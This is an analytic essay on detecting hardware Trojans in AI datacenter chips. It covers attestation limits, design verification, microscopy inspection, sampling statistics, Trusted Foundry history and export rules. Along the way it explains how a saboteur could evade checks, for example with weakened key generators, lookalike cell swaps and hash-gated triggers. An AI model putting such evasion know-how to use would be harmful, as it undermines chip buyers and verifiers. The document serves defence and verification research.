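A root of trust can provide evidence about firmware because it hashes the firmware before running it, but nothing on the chip checks the root of trust in the same way. If a verifier queries the chip to check whether its root of trust matches the published design, the root of trust itself produces the response.

The argument can be put in terms of probability. A verifier who receives a valid report should update its suspicion as follows:

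odds of alteration after the report = odds before × P(valid report if altered) / P(valid report if honest)

If the altered circuit produces valid reports as reliably as an unaltered one, a valid report doesn't change the odds that the chip contains a Trojan. A verifier who starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a Trojan should still think so after a million valid reports. An alteration that spoils some signatures would make valid reports less likely, so attestation can reveal a few manufacturing faults. A competent saboteur would avoid such faults by simulating the altered circuit first.

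Suppose a chip creates its device key with a random number generator weakened in the way Becker and colleagues describe. Its attestation reports are accurate and their signatures valid, but the saboteur can find the key by trying each possible secret. The reports don't include whether someone else could have worked out the key, and that information would be worthless because the same chip would supply it.

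The certificate authority could detect a weakened generator without examining the chip's circuitry, by noticing that two chips have the same key. If the generator can produce only 2^32 different secrets, the probability that at least two chips in a batch of 100,000 share a key is about 69 percent. A saboteur could almost always evade this check by allowing 2^48 possible secrets, which lowers the probability of a duplicate to about 1 in 56,000 but makes the search for each key take 65,536 times as long.

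Adding an owner's secret after delivery, as Caliptra allows, also helps, but only if the circuit really mixes it in, which again depends on honest fabrication. A physically unclonable function (PUF) can show that a chip is the same one somebody enrolled earlier, but if the foundry altered the chip before enrollment, the PUF only confirms that it is the same altered chip.

A second root of trust that checks the first has the same weakness if the same foundry makes both. A second chip from an unrelated maker is more useful, since the two makers might have to cooperate to deceive the verifier. But if the second chip receives only the first one's signed messages, it has no more evidence than any other verifier. To check how the first chip was made, it would have to measure something an altered circuit can't reproduce.

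### Evidence of real cases

There is no publicly confirmed case of a Trojan inside a manufactured chip in ordinary use. In slides for a 2013 conference, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a "real" one and that all examples came from academia. A literature search had nonetheless found 199 papers from 2012 that mentioned the subject. Ten years later, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no reports of Trojans in the wild. Reimann and colleagues say only that practical cases are "not conclusively documented".

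Some claims about hardware Trojans have never been settled. One is that a Trojan stopped a Syrian radar system from warning of an approaching airstrike more than a decade ago. Reimann and colleagues repeat the claim but note that it is difficult to confirm. A radar can fail to give a warning for many other reasons, including jamming, so the failure alone is weak evidence of a Trojan. *Bloomberg Businessweek*'s unverified 2018 story about datacenter motherboards described an extra chip on the board. Even if true, it would show an attack during assembly, not a change to the circuit inside a chip.

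One explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that attackers have much easier options, such as issuing a false certificate or extracting an attestation key, as in TEE.fail. Finding a suitable location for a Trojan takes a lot of work, and Becker and colleagues thought that understanding the design and its test procedure would probably be the limiting factor in practice. An attacker also has to act long before the chip reaches its target, usually can't choose which customer receives it, and can't repair a mistake. A foundry caught inserting a Trojan could lose its customers.

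The other explanation is that Trojans exist and nobody has found them. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points to known supply chain attacks, the latest of which killed people, and infers that undetected malicious hardware is probably in use today. These attacks show that some attackers have the motive and the access, but they are weaker evidence about altered circuits, because a supply chain offers many easier places to interfere. However, few people are able to find a Trojan. Levine says no test can definitively show whether someone has tampered with a chip, and the most thorough examinations destroy the chip.

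The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against Trojans if somebody would probably have found and published a real one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent belief that at least one Trojan is in use. If there was a 90 percent chance that investigators would have exposed it by now, the absence of a case should reduce that belief to about 2 percent. If the chance was only 5 percent, the belief should fall only to about 19 percent. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for advanced chips, because their owners rarely examine them layer by layer. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence about how often Trojans occur, and the argument that they are rare has to rest on their cost.

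Nobody has measured well the effort, tools and skills that a design-specific Trojan requires, and Reimann and colleagues recommend research into them. Sisejkovic and colleagues say that an attacker can implant one "even with basic tooling", but inserting a change is easier than knowing where to put it. A root of trust may be an easier target than the rest of an accelerator, because it is small and its function is well known. If its design is open, as Caliptra's is, outside reviewers can read the circuit description, which makes it harder for the designer to hide a Trojan. The foundry can read the same description, which probably makes it easier to add one. The A2 and Ibex studies both used open-source processors.

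The likely choice also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to steal one set of model weights would do better to bribe an employee or extract a key. A state that wants to be able to disable a rival's datacenters during a war has more reason to consider a Trojan, because a Trojan could reach thousands of machines and no firmware update would remove it. Reimann and colleagues report that US military and intelligence executives regard Trojans as one of the most serious threats the country could face in wartime.

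Better protection elsewhere would also make the foundry a more attractive target. Yang and colleagues observe that better software security has pushed attackers into lower layers of the machine. If datacenters adopt sealed enclosures, firmware that needs several signatures and public logs of certificates, many of the easier attacks will become harder, while altering the chip at the foundry will be about as hard as before. If rival states made an agreement that relied on all these protections, each state would have a stronger reason to attack the manufacturing stage.

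## Checking a finished chip against its design

A buyer who suspects a foundry of adding a Trojan can take a chip apart and compare it with the layout. A perfect match would clear the foundry but not the designer, so the buyer also has to check the design for backdoors.

A chip company's normal quality control checks only that a circuit does what the specification requires. A security reviewer has to confirm that the circuit does nothing else, but nobody can list in advance everything else it might do.

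### Looking for a backdoor in the design

Reading a circuit description works best on small circuits, and simulation covers only the inputs somebody tries, so both will probably miss a rare trigger.

Formal verification treats the circuit as a set of logical equations. The reviewer writes a rule as a property, such as that the debug port must never output the device key, and a program called a solver looks for any combination of inputs and internal states that violates it. If a Trojan releases the key on receiving one particular 64-bit number, the solver can usually work out that number from the equations without trying values one by one, whereas random testing could take centuries to find it. If no violation is possible, the solver may be able to prove that the rule holds for every input.

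The proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Proving that the key never reaches the debug port doesn't show that it never reaches the network connection. Solvers also run out of time on large or awkward circuits, and a saboteur could exploit this by making the trigger hash its input and compare the result with a stored value. The solver would have to reverse the hash to find the input that activates the trigger, so it would neither find a violation nor rule one out. A careful reviewer would treat this inconclusive result as a failed check and ask what the hash circuit is for, but a design team close to its deadline might accept it.

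The buyer of a licensed circuit block wants to verify it before paying, but the vendor doesn't want to reveal the circuit, and the buyer's list of properties to check may reveal what the buyer is building. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a way for them to run a formal check together without relying on a third party or revealing either secret, though the buyer still has to think of the right properties.

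Design verification is already perhaps the biggest challenge in chip design, according to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, and AI tools that produce designs quickly leave more to verify. But AI tools can also do some of the checking. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied an automated workflow to NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. Language models identified what needed protection, described possible attacks and wrote tests for the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator.

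None of the 50 bits in a request to this module specifies what the sender is allowed to do. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of the 31 test requests without checking the sender's privileges. The remaining request was for an unused address, and the module accepted that too. Hasan and colleagues don't call this an exploitable flaw, because a company that uses the design may filter requests before they reach the module. A missing access check is also easier to find than a deliberate backdoor, because public catalogs of common weaknesses describe it and a tool can search for it. Somebody hiding a backdoor would try to avoid anything in the catalogs.

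Hasan and colleagues insist that simulation or formal proof must support whatever the AI produces. A buyer therefore doesn't have to trust the AI tool's findings, since anyone with the design can repeat the simulation or check the proof.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small chip design partly generated from checked proofs. AI agents built the design and its software in seven days. They wrote some of it in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The version submitted for manufacture on 10 August 2026 had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from material the kernel had checked, and the agents wrote ordinary circuit code for the other 614.

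The project then traced all 288 flip-flops into the finished layout with no mismatches. It also accounted for another 64, in a block that the designers had deliberately disabled and the design software had removed. A trace like this helps detect a design tool that secretly alters the design, but a list of flip-flops alone wouldn't reveal a change to the logic gates between them. The trace ends at the layout, which is what the foundry receives.

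### Ways to examine the silicon

The methods for examining a manufactured chip differ in how much detail they reveal and whether anyone can use the chip afterwards.

| Method | What it reveals | Does the chip survive? | What the result is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Wrong outputs for the inputs tried | Yes | Outputs predicted from the design |
| Power or timing fingerprint | Unusual current or delay | Yes | Readings from good chips, or a simulation |
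| Infrared imaging through the silicon | Large blocks and their positions | Usually | The layout or a good chip |
| X-ray imaging | Metal wiring, in three dimensions | Yes, in principle | The layout or a good chip |
| Electron microscopy | Individual cells, contacts and wires | No | The layout or a good chip |

A power fingerprint can reveal a Trojan that no functional test triggers, because the extra circuitry may draw current even when inactive. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* proposes power screening as a middle tier between functional tests and physical inspection. Functional tests are quick but provide negligible assurance against a sophisticated change, while X-ray imaging and taking chips apart are too slow and expensive to use on every device.

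That proposal is for microcontrollers, which use very little power. A Trojan that draws one microwatt in a 700-watt accelerator changes the total by about one part in 700 million. Averaging N measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so a tester who takes enough measurements can detect quite small differences. But two chips without Trojans also differ slightly because of normal manufacturing variation, which averaging doesn't remove. The tester would do better to measure small regions of the chip separately, or to compare different operations on the same chip.

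Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip, provided the package leaves the back exposed. The wavelength limits the detail:

smallest visible spacing ≈ wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and in air it is always below 1. At a wavelength of 1,100 nm, an ordinary lens therefore can't separate features less than about 550 nm apart. Special lenses pressed against the silicon do better, but transistors in a leading AI chip are only about 50 nm apart. Infrared imaging could reveal a substituted die or a missing block of memory, but not a single altered gate.

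X-rays can show much finer detail, but Dorschel and colleagues point out that the most detailed X-ray methods so far need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense beams. A datacenter can't send every chip to one.

Electron microscopy is the practical way to see individual cells. Technicians can thin the chip from the back until the lowest layer of circuitry is visible, or remove the layers one at a time to photograph all the wiring. Both methods destroy the chip. Ordinary electron images also don't show altered dopants or any difference between the identical-looking cells that Dorschel and colleagues found.

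Some inspectors compare a suspect chip with a "golden" chip, which they already believe to be good. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) describes a method of photographing both chips and mapping the differences. Comparing the suspect chip with the layout is safer, because two chips from the same compromised production run may match each other. An inspector can also record the power fingerprints of 20 chips, then take the chips apart and image them. If all 20 match the layout, their fingerprints can serve as the reference for cheaper tests on the rest of the batch.

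### A test with hidden changes

The best public evidence on electron microscopy comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), presented at a security conference in 2023. The study used the four chips, from 90 to 28 nm, whose images Dorschel and colleagues later reanalyzed. A red team made small changes to the layouts to represent Trojans. A blue team photographed the chips from the back and looked for every difference between the images and the layouts.

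According to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, the red team modified the design files for chips that one of the researchers had already built, instead of having altered chips manufactured. This shortcut is reasonable because the comparison has to find the same mismatch whether the chip or the design file has changed.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, All About Circuits reported. It found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nm, so all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. According to Electronics For You, the researchers examined more than 1.5 million standard cells and wrongly flagged 500, about one in 3,000. Neither publication makes clear whether the 500 includes cells on the 28 nm chip, where Dorschel and colleagues say most of the false alarms occurred. At 28 nm, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

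The blue team thought machine learning could probably find the changes it had missed, according to CASA's *detecting manipulations in microchips*. Dorschel and colleagues later found every change at all four nodes with a simpler method. They used the via positions from their study of lookalike cells, and flagged a cell if it looked more like another type than the one listed in the layout. This method gave fewer false alarms on three of the chips, but substantially more on the 65 nm chip, where it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

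These are good results against changes that the red team chose at random. A saboteur would swap cells that look alike, so Dorschel and colleagues also tested their method on the ten most similar pairs of cells at each node. At 65 nm it missed at most about 20 percent of the swaps for eight pairs and about half for the other two. At 28 nm it missed most swaps between the five pairs with identical via patterns, and no algorithm that uses only vias can do much better. If a design uses cells that have a lookalike, the chance of catching a skilled attacker could therefore be close to zero, so the 92.5 percent from the original test does not measure that chance.

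The test also covered only the part of each chip that contains standard cells, and pictures of the lowest layer don't show changes to the wiring above it.

### From test chips to an AI accelerator

NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimeters, and the later B200 has 208 billion on two dies. The cells that Puschner and colleagues examined on all four chips contained about 15 million transistors in total, assuming an average of ten per standard cell. An H100 has more than 5,000 times as many.

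False alarms would still be manageable at this scale. If half of the H100's transistors are in standard cells, with ten transistors per cell, and the rest are in memory arrays, the chip has 4 billion standard cells. One false alarm per 3,000 cells would produce about 1.3 million. At ten seconds each, an analyst would need about 3,700 hours, or two working years, to check them. A company or a government could pay for that work on an important design, and software could probably dismiss many of the false alarms.

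Taking the pictures is harder. The University of Florida gives imaging times of about two minutes to almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm. Two minutes is enough for a single picture of the whole chip, but its pixels are roughly ten times as wide as a 130 nm feature. The 31-day time is for thousands of pictures with pixels about 10 nm wide.

At 10 nm per pixel, an image of one layer of an H100 has about 8.1 trillion pixels. At 3.2 microseconds per pixel, the fastest scanning speed in the lecture, one microscope would need about 300 days to capture it. Imaging every layer would multiply this time, and the H100's smallest features may need smaller pixels. Using several microscopes, or newer machines with many electron beams, could shorten the work enough for a rich company or a state to image a few chips, but not thousands.

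No comparable public test has covered a chip made at a leading node. One of the researchers told COMPAMED that image quality gets worse as the features shrink. A better microscope solves that problem, but Dorschel and colleagues also expect the cells themselves to look more alike, which it does not solve.

### Which layout the inspector compares

The inspector needs a layout to compare with the pictures, and the layout is one of a chip company's most valuable secrets. Even the public data from the Puschner study, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes only a simplified layout showing the cell outlines.

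An inspector needs software that can identify wires and contacts in microscope images, and training it normally requires images of the secret circuit. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) proposes using a few real images to generate artificial ones that look similar but contain different circuits. Outside laboratories can then use the trained software without learning the design from it. However, someone who has the real layout must still make the final comparison, and if the chip company does this, a buyer who distrusts the company gains little.

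The company could also give the inspector the wrong layout. Even after reviewers approve the source code of a root of trust, the company could add a Trojan while converting the code to a layout. If it then sent that layout to both the foundry and the inspector, the chip would match the layout despite the Trojan. To rule this out, the inspector needs evidence for each conversion step and a hash of the final layout to confirm that everyone is using the same file.

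Comparing the scanned chip directly with the source code would be simpler, but it requires automatic reverse engineering, which nobody has yet developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison among the open research problems for verifying agreements between states.

### How many chips to inspect

Because electron microscopy destroys chips, an inspector can examine only a sample. Let p be the fraction of chips inspected, d the probability that an inspection recognizes an altered chip, and n the number of altered chips. Each altered chip has a probability pd of being both selected and recognized, so it escapes with probability 1 − pd. The chance that inspectors detect at least one is therefore about

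1 − (1 − pd)^n

If they inspect one chip in 1,000, so that p = 0.001, the results are:

| Altered chips (n) | Recognition rate (d) | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |

The formula behind the 63 percent figure gives the chance that somebody samples at least one altered chip. One report on FlexHEG, the proposal for guarantee processors beside AI chips, gives the same figure but mislabels the formula as the chance of nobody sampling one.

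As with seals, inspecting a sample of chips works better for enforcing an agreement than for protecting a secret. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to evade rules on AI development has to compromise many chips, whereas a thief of model weights may need to compromise only one.

The formula also assumes that inspections are independent. This is reasonable if d represents accidents such as dust on the sample, but not if every altered chip contains the same Trojan. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors' method can detect that Trojan at all. With 10,000 altered chips, the formula gives a 99.3 percent chance of detection. The real chance can't exceed 50 percent, because if the method misses the Trojan in one chip, it misses it in all of them. Inspecting more chips doesn't help in that case, so the money would be better spent on a different method.

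A foundry that alters a mask affects every chip made with it. If it uses the altered mask for a run of 100,000 chips, any chip picked at random will contain the Trojan, but the inspector must still be able to see it. A cautious foundry might instead make a second, altered set of masks and use it for only one wafer. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 dies the size of an H100, so inspecting one chip in 1,000 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including one from that wafer. Inspecting one die from every wafer would guarantee a sample from the altered one, but it would destroy about 1.7 percent of all the chips and require far more microscopes than anyone is likely to have for this purpose.

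The foundry must have no control over which chips are inspected. If it knows which ones the inspectors will take, it can make those to the design and alter the others. Inspectors should therefore choose only after production has ended, and somebody has to guard the remaining chips until the results arrive, which could take months.

Participants in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion hosted by Flashbots, thought destructive inspection was probably the most powerful technique and the hardest to build a protocol around. Because inspection destroys the chip, the buyer receives a different one and has to rely on whoever chose the sample, inspected it and guarded the rest.

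### Combining the methods

Ilhan and colleagues evaluated the existing countermeasures in April 2026 and concluded that no single technique is sufficient. They want several layers, with the strongest checks for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would verify the results, and companies would share data in ways that protect their designs.

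Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order for some of the layers. Designers would first protect the layout file with signatures, access controls and a record of every change, and avoid cells that have a lookalike. Every chip would then get functional and power tests, and a sample of important chips would be imaged with an electron microscope. Imaging that reveals dopants costs more and would be reserved for cases that justify it. The early steps cost little and improve the later ones. For example, avoiding lookalikes raises d for swapped cells.

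The part of an AI datacenter chip that most deserves close inspection may be small. A root of trust like Caliptra covers less than one square millimeter, so a microscope with the same speed and pixel size as before could photograph one layer of it in about nine hours, compared with 300 days for a layer of the whole die. Inspectors could therefore examine the root of trust in many chips and the whole die in only a few. They would also have to follow the wires that leave the root of trust, because a Trojan just outside the inspected area could still interfere with its signals.

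The neutral verifiers that Ilhan and colleagues propose would have to be trusted, since a dishonest laboratory could approve an altered chip. Rival states could reduce this risk by each sending samples from the same batch to a laboratory of their own. A foundry would then have to deceive or corrupt all the laboratories, but the chip company would have to let each laboratory compare its pictures of the chip with the layout.

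## The argument for a small set of trusted foundries and suppliers

No laboratory can be sure of finding every Trojan in a finished chip, so a buyer might try to stop anyone from inserting one in the first place. It would choose a few manufacturers, have somebody watch them, and refuse chips from anywhere else. The argument for doing this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can reliably find certain malicious changes once a chip is finished.
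2. Assurance against those changes must therefore come from control of production.
3. Control costs money at every site, and each site's owner has to let the overseers in.
4. Only a few sites can make leading-edge chips anyway.
5. Buyers should therefore confine their trust to a few sites and oversee those well.

A foundry on the buyer's list would be a trusted foundry, meaning that an authority accredits or oversees it and customers accept that the chips it makes match the design.

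The first premise is true for now, because ordinary electron microscopy can miss altered dopants and cells swapped for lookalikes. But it is true only of certain changes, and better imaging could detect some of them.

The second premise goes too far. An overseer in the factory can't see altered dopants either, but can limit access to the masks and the layout file, and can increase the number of people who would have to keep any tampering secret. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, a page from the Pentagon agency that accredits chip suppliers, defines trust as confidence gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. That assessment gives evidence about the makers, and the buyer still has to infer that the chip is good. A buyer could also arrange its machines so that one bad chip does little damage, and would then need less assurance from any factory.

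Controlling the foundry also doesn't protect against the designer, who could hide a backdoor or sign harmful firmware. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier who distrusts the designer can't trust its performance figures either. If an accelerator were secretly twice as fast as the designer claimed, its owner could do twice the computing that an agreement allowed. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check, or scanning the circuit and measuring the clock speed for a precise one.

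On the third premise, paying inspectors is easier than getting them into the plants. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each post needs about five people once holidays and sick leave are included. Three blocs and 20 sites would therefore require 300 people, whose wages would be a small expense for an industry whose most advanced plants can cost several billion dollars a year. Covering all 16,000 suppliers of a large semiconductor company would take 240,000 people. Access is harder to secure because the owner of a leading-edge plant has many customers and little reason to let one of them post inspectors inside.

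### How few companies make leading AI chips

The fourth premise has the best support. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the chokepoints in the AI accelerator supply chain.

| Stage | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC makes almost all of them |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns | ASML alone |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
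| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC dominates, with no rival of comparable scale or yield |

The companies in the table have different kinds of power. ASML could withhold machines or repairs, but it would find it hard to add a particular circuit to a particular chip, because a lithography machine prints whatever is on the mask. TSMC could alter the processor, the package or both, and a memory maker could supply an altered stack.

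Overseeing a single company can also mean overseeing several sites. TSMC has advanced plants in Taiwan and Arizona, and an overseer would need people in every plant that makes or packages the chips in question.

Koopmanschap and Barten use this concentration to argue instead for tracking every new accelerator from fabrication to installation, and they note that in the worst case governments could halt production altogether, because so few plants exist. To halt a plant, a government needs to know where it is and have power over it, but anyone vouching for its chips has to know what happens inside. With so few companies, it is therefore much easier to control how many chips exist than to establish that each one matches its design.

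A short list of foundries can still leave a long list of trusted parties, as the US military found in practice. An accelerator made in an overseen plant still contains licensed circuit blocks, and design software from outside the plant has processed all of its logic. If the mask maker, the tester and the company that installs the keys are separate firms, each needs its own overseer.

### Twenty years of the Trusted Foundry program

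The US government has tried more than one way of confining chip manufacture to trusted suppliers. From 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) had its own chip laboratory, which National Semiconductor ran, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Trusted Foundry program followed in 2004, and the Department of Defense signed a ten-year contract that made IBM its only provider of secure foundry services.

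A trusted foundry alone was not enough, so by 2007 the program also covered firms that design, assemble, test and package chips. These firms could use their trusted status when bidding for work but had no guaranteed yearly contracts. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the US government's audit office, GAO, counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014. Accreditation included security clearances for buildings and staff. NDIA (2023), a defense industry association, counted 193 accredited services in nine areas in October 2023. *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, by Chen and Shen, put the number of accredited US companies at 83. The list includes mask makers and brokers, since a broker can substitute one chip for another.

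IBM was the only one of the 64 suppliers that offered the leading-edge technology the department needed. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would hand over its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, and it had done so by July 2015. GlobalFoundries operated in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. A US committee that reviews foreign investments had to approve the deal. According to the Potomac Institute, GlobalFoundries formed a separate US subsidiary, which had to sign a special security agreement before it could take over the trusted contract. At a hearing in the US House of Representatives, a speaker said many committee members doubted that the department could keep its lead in critical microelectronics.

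Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that after the sale the government's single trusted plant was still limited to processes of 32 nm and larger, and that officials hoped to use leading-edge technology from several plants by 2019. In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided not to develop processes below 12 nm. The program could then no longer guarantee access to the most advanced chips, and it could not supply an accelerator like the H100, which TSMC makes on a far smaller node.

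The department had little power to prevent any of this. GAO explained that the department buys small numbers of unusual chips, some of them made with old technology that has no commercial demand, while the industry earns its money from large volumes of consumer electronics. The third premise therefore leaves out the fact that a buyer who trusts only one plant needs enough influence to keep it open and up to date, besides paying for oversight. A large cloud company buying accelerators has far more influence than the Pentagon had, though it competes with its rivals for the same capacity.

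GlobalFoundries remains a trusted supplier of older technology. Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* reported that the company's plant in Malta, New York, received Category 1A accreditation. Defense and Munitions quotes a company executive who calls this the highest level of accredited chip manufacturing security anywhere. In September 2023, GlobalFoundries received a new ten-year contract for chips at 12 nm and larger. For the most advanced chips, the department awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 under the Secure Enclave program. Blessing warns that the department is unprepared for the commercial decisions Intel may make about its newest process, which is much the same problem it had with IBM.

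The program's documented failure was in providing access to advanced chips, and it is hard to say whether accreditation kept Trojans out. Officials often waived the requirement to use a trusted supplier because of cost or schedule, so many military chips came from outside the program. No public record shows an accredited supplier inserting a Trojan, but nobody has published inspections thorough enough to make that reassuring.

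### The move toward checking commercial chips

The idea of using ordinary commercial foundries was around before GlobalFoundries dropped out. NDIA's *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group Team 4 White Paper* (2017) recommended a review process for making selected military chips in commercial plants. In May 2020 a senior defense official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the Department of Defense was adopting a "zero trust" approach. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) quotes the principle, which is to assume that nothing the department buys is safe and to validate everything before use.

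The replacement was a method called quantifiable assurance. An engineering team analyzes the possible threats to a chip and the countermeasures against each, then writes a plan that explains how to apply the countermeasures and justifies any remaining risks. Both the analysis and the plan are then evaluated. Much of the evidence comes from the factory. According to a congressional report quoted by the U.S. Air Force, the approach relies on data from each step of commercial design and production.

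If a foundry records the settings and measurements for every wafer, an analyst may notice that one wafer spent longer than the others in a certain machine. But a dishonest foundry could falsify its records, so the method works best against an insider who can alter a wafer but not the data. To catch the foundry itself, the analyst would need readings that the foundry can't change, or a sample of chips to compare with the records.

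Putting the method into practice was slow. The department missed Congress's January 2021 deadline for new security standards. The NSA was supposed to help lead the work by analyzing threats, but it declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. A year later, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering objected that nobody could plan a transition to a method before proving that it worked. He also complained that DoD OIG had mischaracterized the effectiveness of the trusted foundry model. DoD OIG replied that it had not assessed the effectiveness of either model.

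DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction that took effect in June, keeps both accredited suppliers and "evidence-based assurance". Parts of the department must buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. More generally, they can meet their needs with an accredited supplier, evidence-based assurance or another risk-based method that the head of the organization approves. Evidence-based assurance covers the chip's security features, its test results and the handling of licensed circuit blocks. Using an accredited supplier also counts as evidence.

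This seems a sensible outcome, although Blessing notes that officials can still waive the requirements. It also weakens the second premise of the confinement argument, because the most experienced buyer of trusted chips now treats control of production as one source of assurance among several. Other US guidance takes a similar approach. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of hardware assurance for custom chips. Rambus, which sells circuit blocks and so has an interest in the matter, says newer guidance considers threats from the first design requirements to the user documentation. Even when every stage uses trusted processes, a buyer has to ask whether the controls at each stage are good enough for the purpose.

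### What "approved" means in the November 2026 export rule

The United States also keeps lists of acceptable companies for a different reason. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on advanced chips, effective three days later. Among other things, it tightens the conditions under which foundries and packaging companies may deliver chips to the firms that designed them.

US regulators presume that certain advanced logic chips are datacenter AI chips, which need an export license. A foundry could previously overcome this presumption in several ways. According to the National Law Review (2026), a new rule removes two of them when the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of several country groups that include China. The same applies to designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers generally have to be "approved" or "authorized".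 A separate provision requires a license to deliver certain advanced chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized.

According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, only chip designers based in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries can qualify as "authorized". Israel is outside those groups, so an Israeli designer faces immediate disruption unless it already has "approved" status.

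Some foundries and approved packagers may attest to a finished chip's characteristics to show that it doesn't fall under the strictest controls. The new rule narrows this option for designers in the listed countries. The government relies on the packager only to report truthfully what kind of chip it packaged and for whom.

The export rule's purpose, as quoted by Holland & Knight, is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". "Trusted" here means trusted not to let chips, or the use of chips, reach the wrong customer. An approved packager that put an altered die into every package would break a datacenter's trust, but it might still comply with the rule if it reported the chip's class and customer correctly. An Israeli designer whose chips matched their layouts perfectly could still fail to qualify.

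| | Trusted Foundry accreditation | November 2026 export rule | Proposed flexHEG oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct it targets | Tampering, leaks and disrupted supply | Chips or computing reaching restricted users | Tampering with the guarantee processor |
| Who decides | US Department of Defense | US Department of Commerce | An international body, member states or both |
| Main evidence | Clearances, people and processes | Headquarters, ownership, attestations and records | Resident inspectors, tests and samples |
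| Intended beneficiary | US military | US government | States that distrust one another |

Diversion is hard to stop even with few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Somebody knew where each of the 20.2 million chips was when it left the factory, so the uncertainty about who owns the other 4.5 million arose later.

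### Watching a chip being made

Aarne and Petrie describe the most detailed public plan for overseeing production on behalf of states that don't trust each other. The plan is part of the flexHEG proposal and focuses on the guarantee processor beside each AI chip. Nobody has put it into practice.

The plan begins with the factory's equipment, some of which could be locked to produce only the agreed design. A representative of the international body would have to authorize any other design. The lock wouldn't detect tampering in the agreed design itself. If somebody used the method Dorschel and colleagues describe to swap cells in the layout file before the lock was set, the machines would reproduce the altered layout. Inspectors would therefore have to check the file's hash against that of the version all the states had reviewed. The states would also have to trust the company that builds the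 lock.

Locking is more practical for a guarantee processor than for the accelerator beside it. A leading foundry uses the same machines for many customers, so dedicating a production line to one design would waste expensive capacity whenever orders fell.

Cameras and resident staff would monitor every participating facility, with strict limits on who may enter. Employees would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. The chips would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.

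After fabrication, somebody other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor, ideally the international body, several member states, or both. The chips from each production line would go to different testing facilities at random. The benefit of this is easy to calculate. If a foundry has altered n chips and corrupted one of k equally busy facilities, the chance that all the altered chips go there is about

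(1/k)^n

If chips are allocated at random among five facilities, the chance that three altered chips all go to the foundry's one accomplice is 0.8 percent. With ten altered chips, it is about one in 10 million. A foundry that could choose where its chips went would send all the altered ones to its accomplice. With random allocation, a cheat would have to corrupt nearly all the facilities or the process that makes the random choice.

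Testing at five facilities helps only if an honest facility would notice the alteration. A Trojan that activates only on a rare 64-bit value will probably pass at all five. The plan therefore sends a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for much longer examination. Testers would give these devices many unusual inputs, try to break into them to see whether they disable themselves, and image at least some of the chips in detail.

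The devices that pass would also go to customers at random, which would make it hard to aim a bad batch at one victim. A customer who takes 5,000 devices from a run of 100,000 that includes 100 altered ones would receive about five of them instead of all 100. But the customer would still have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one, which may be enough to steal a model.

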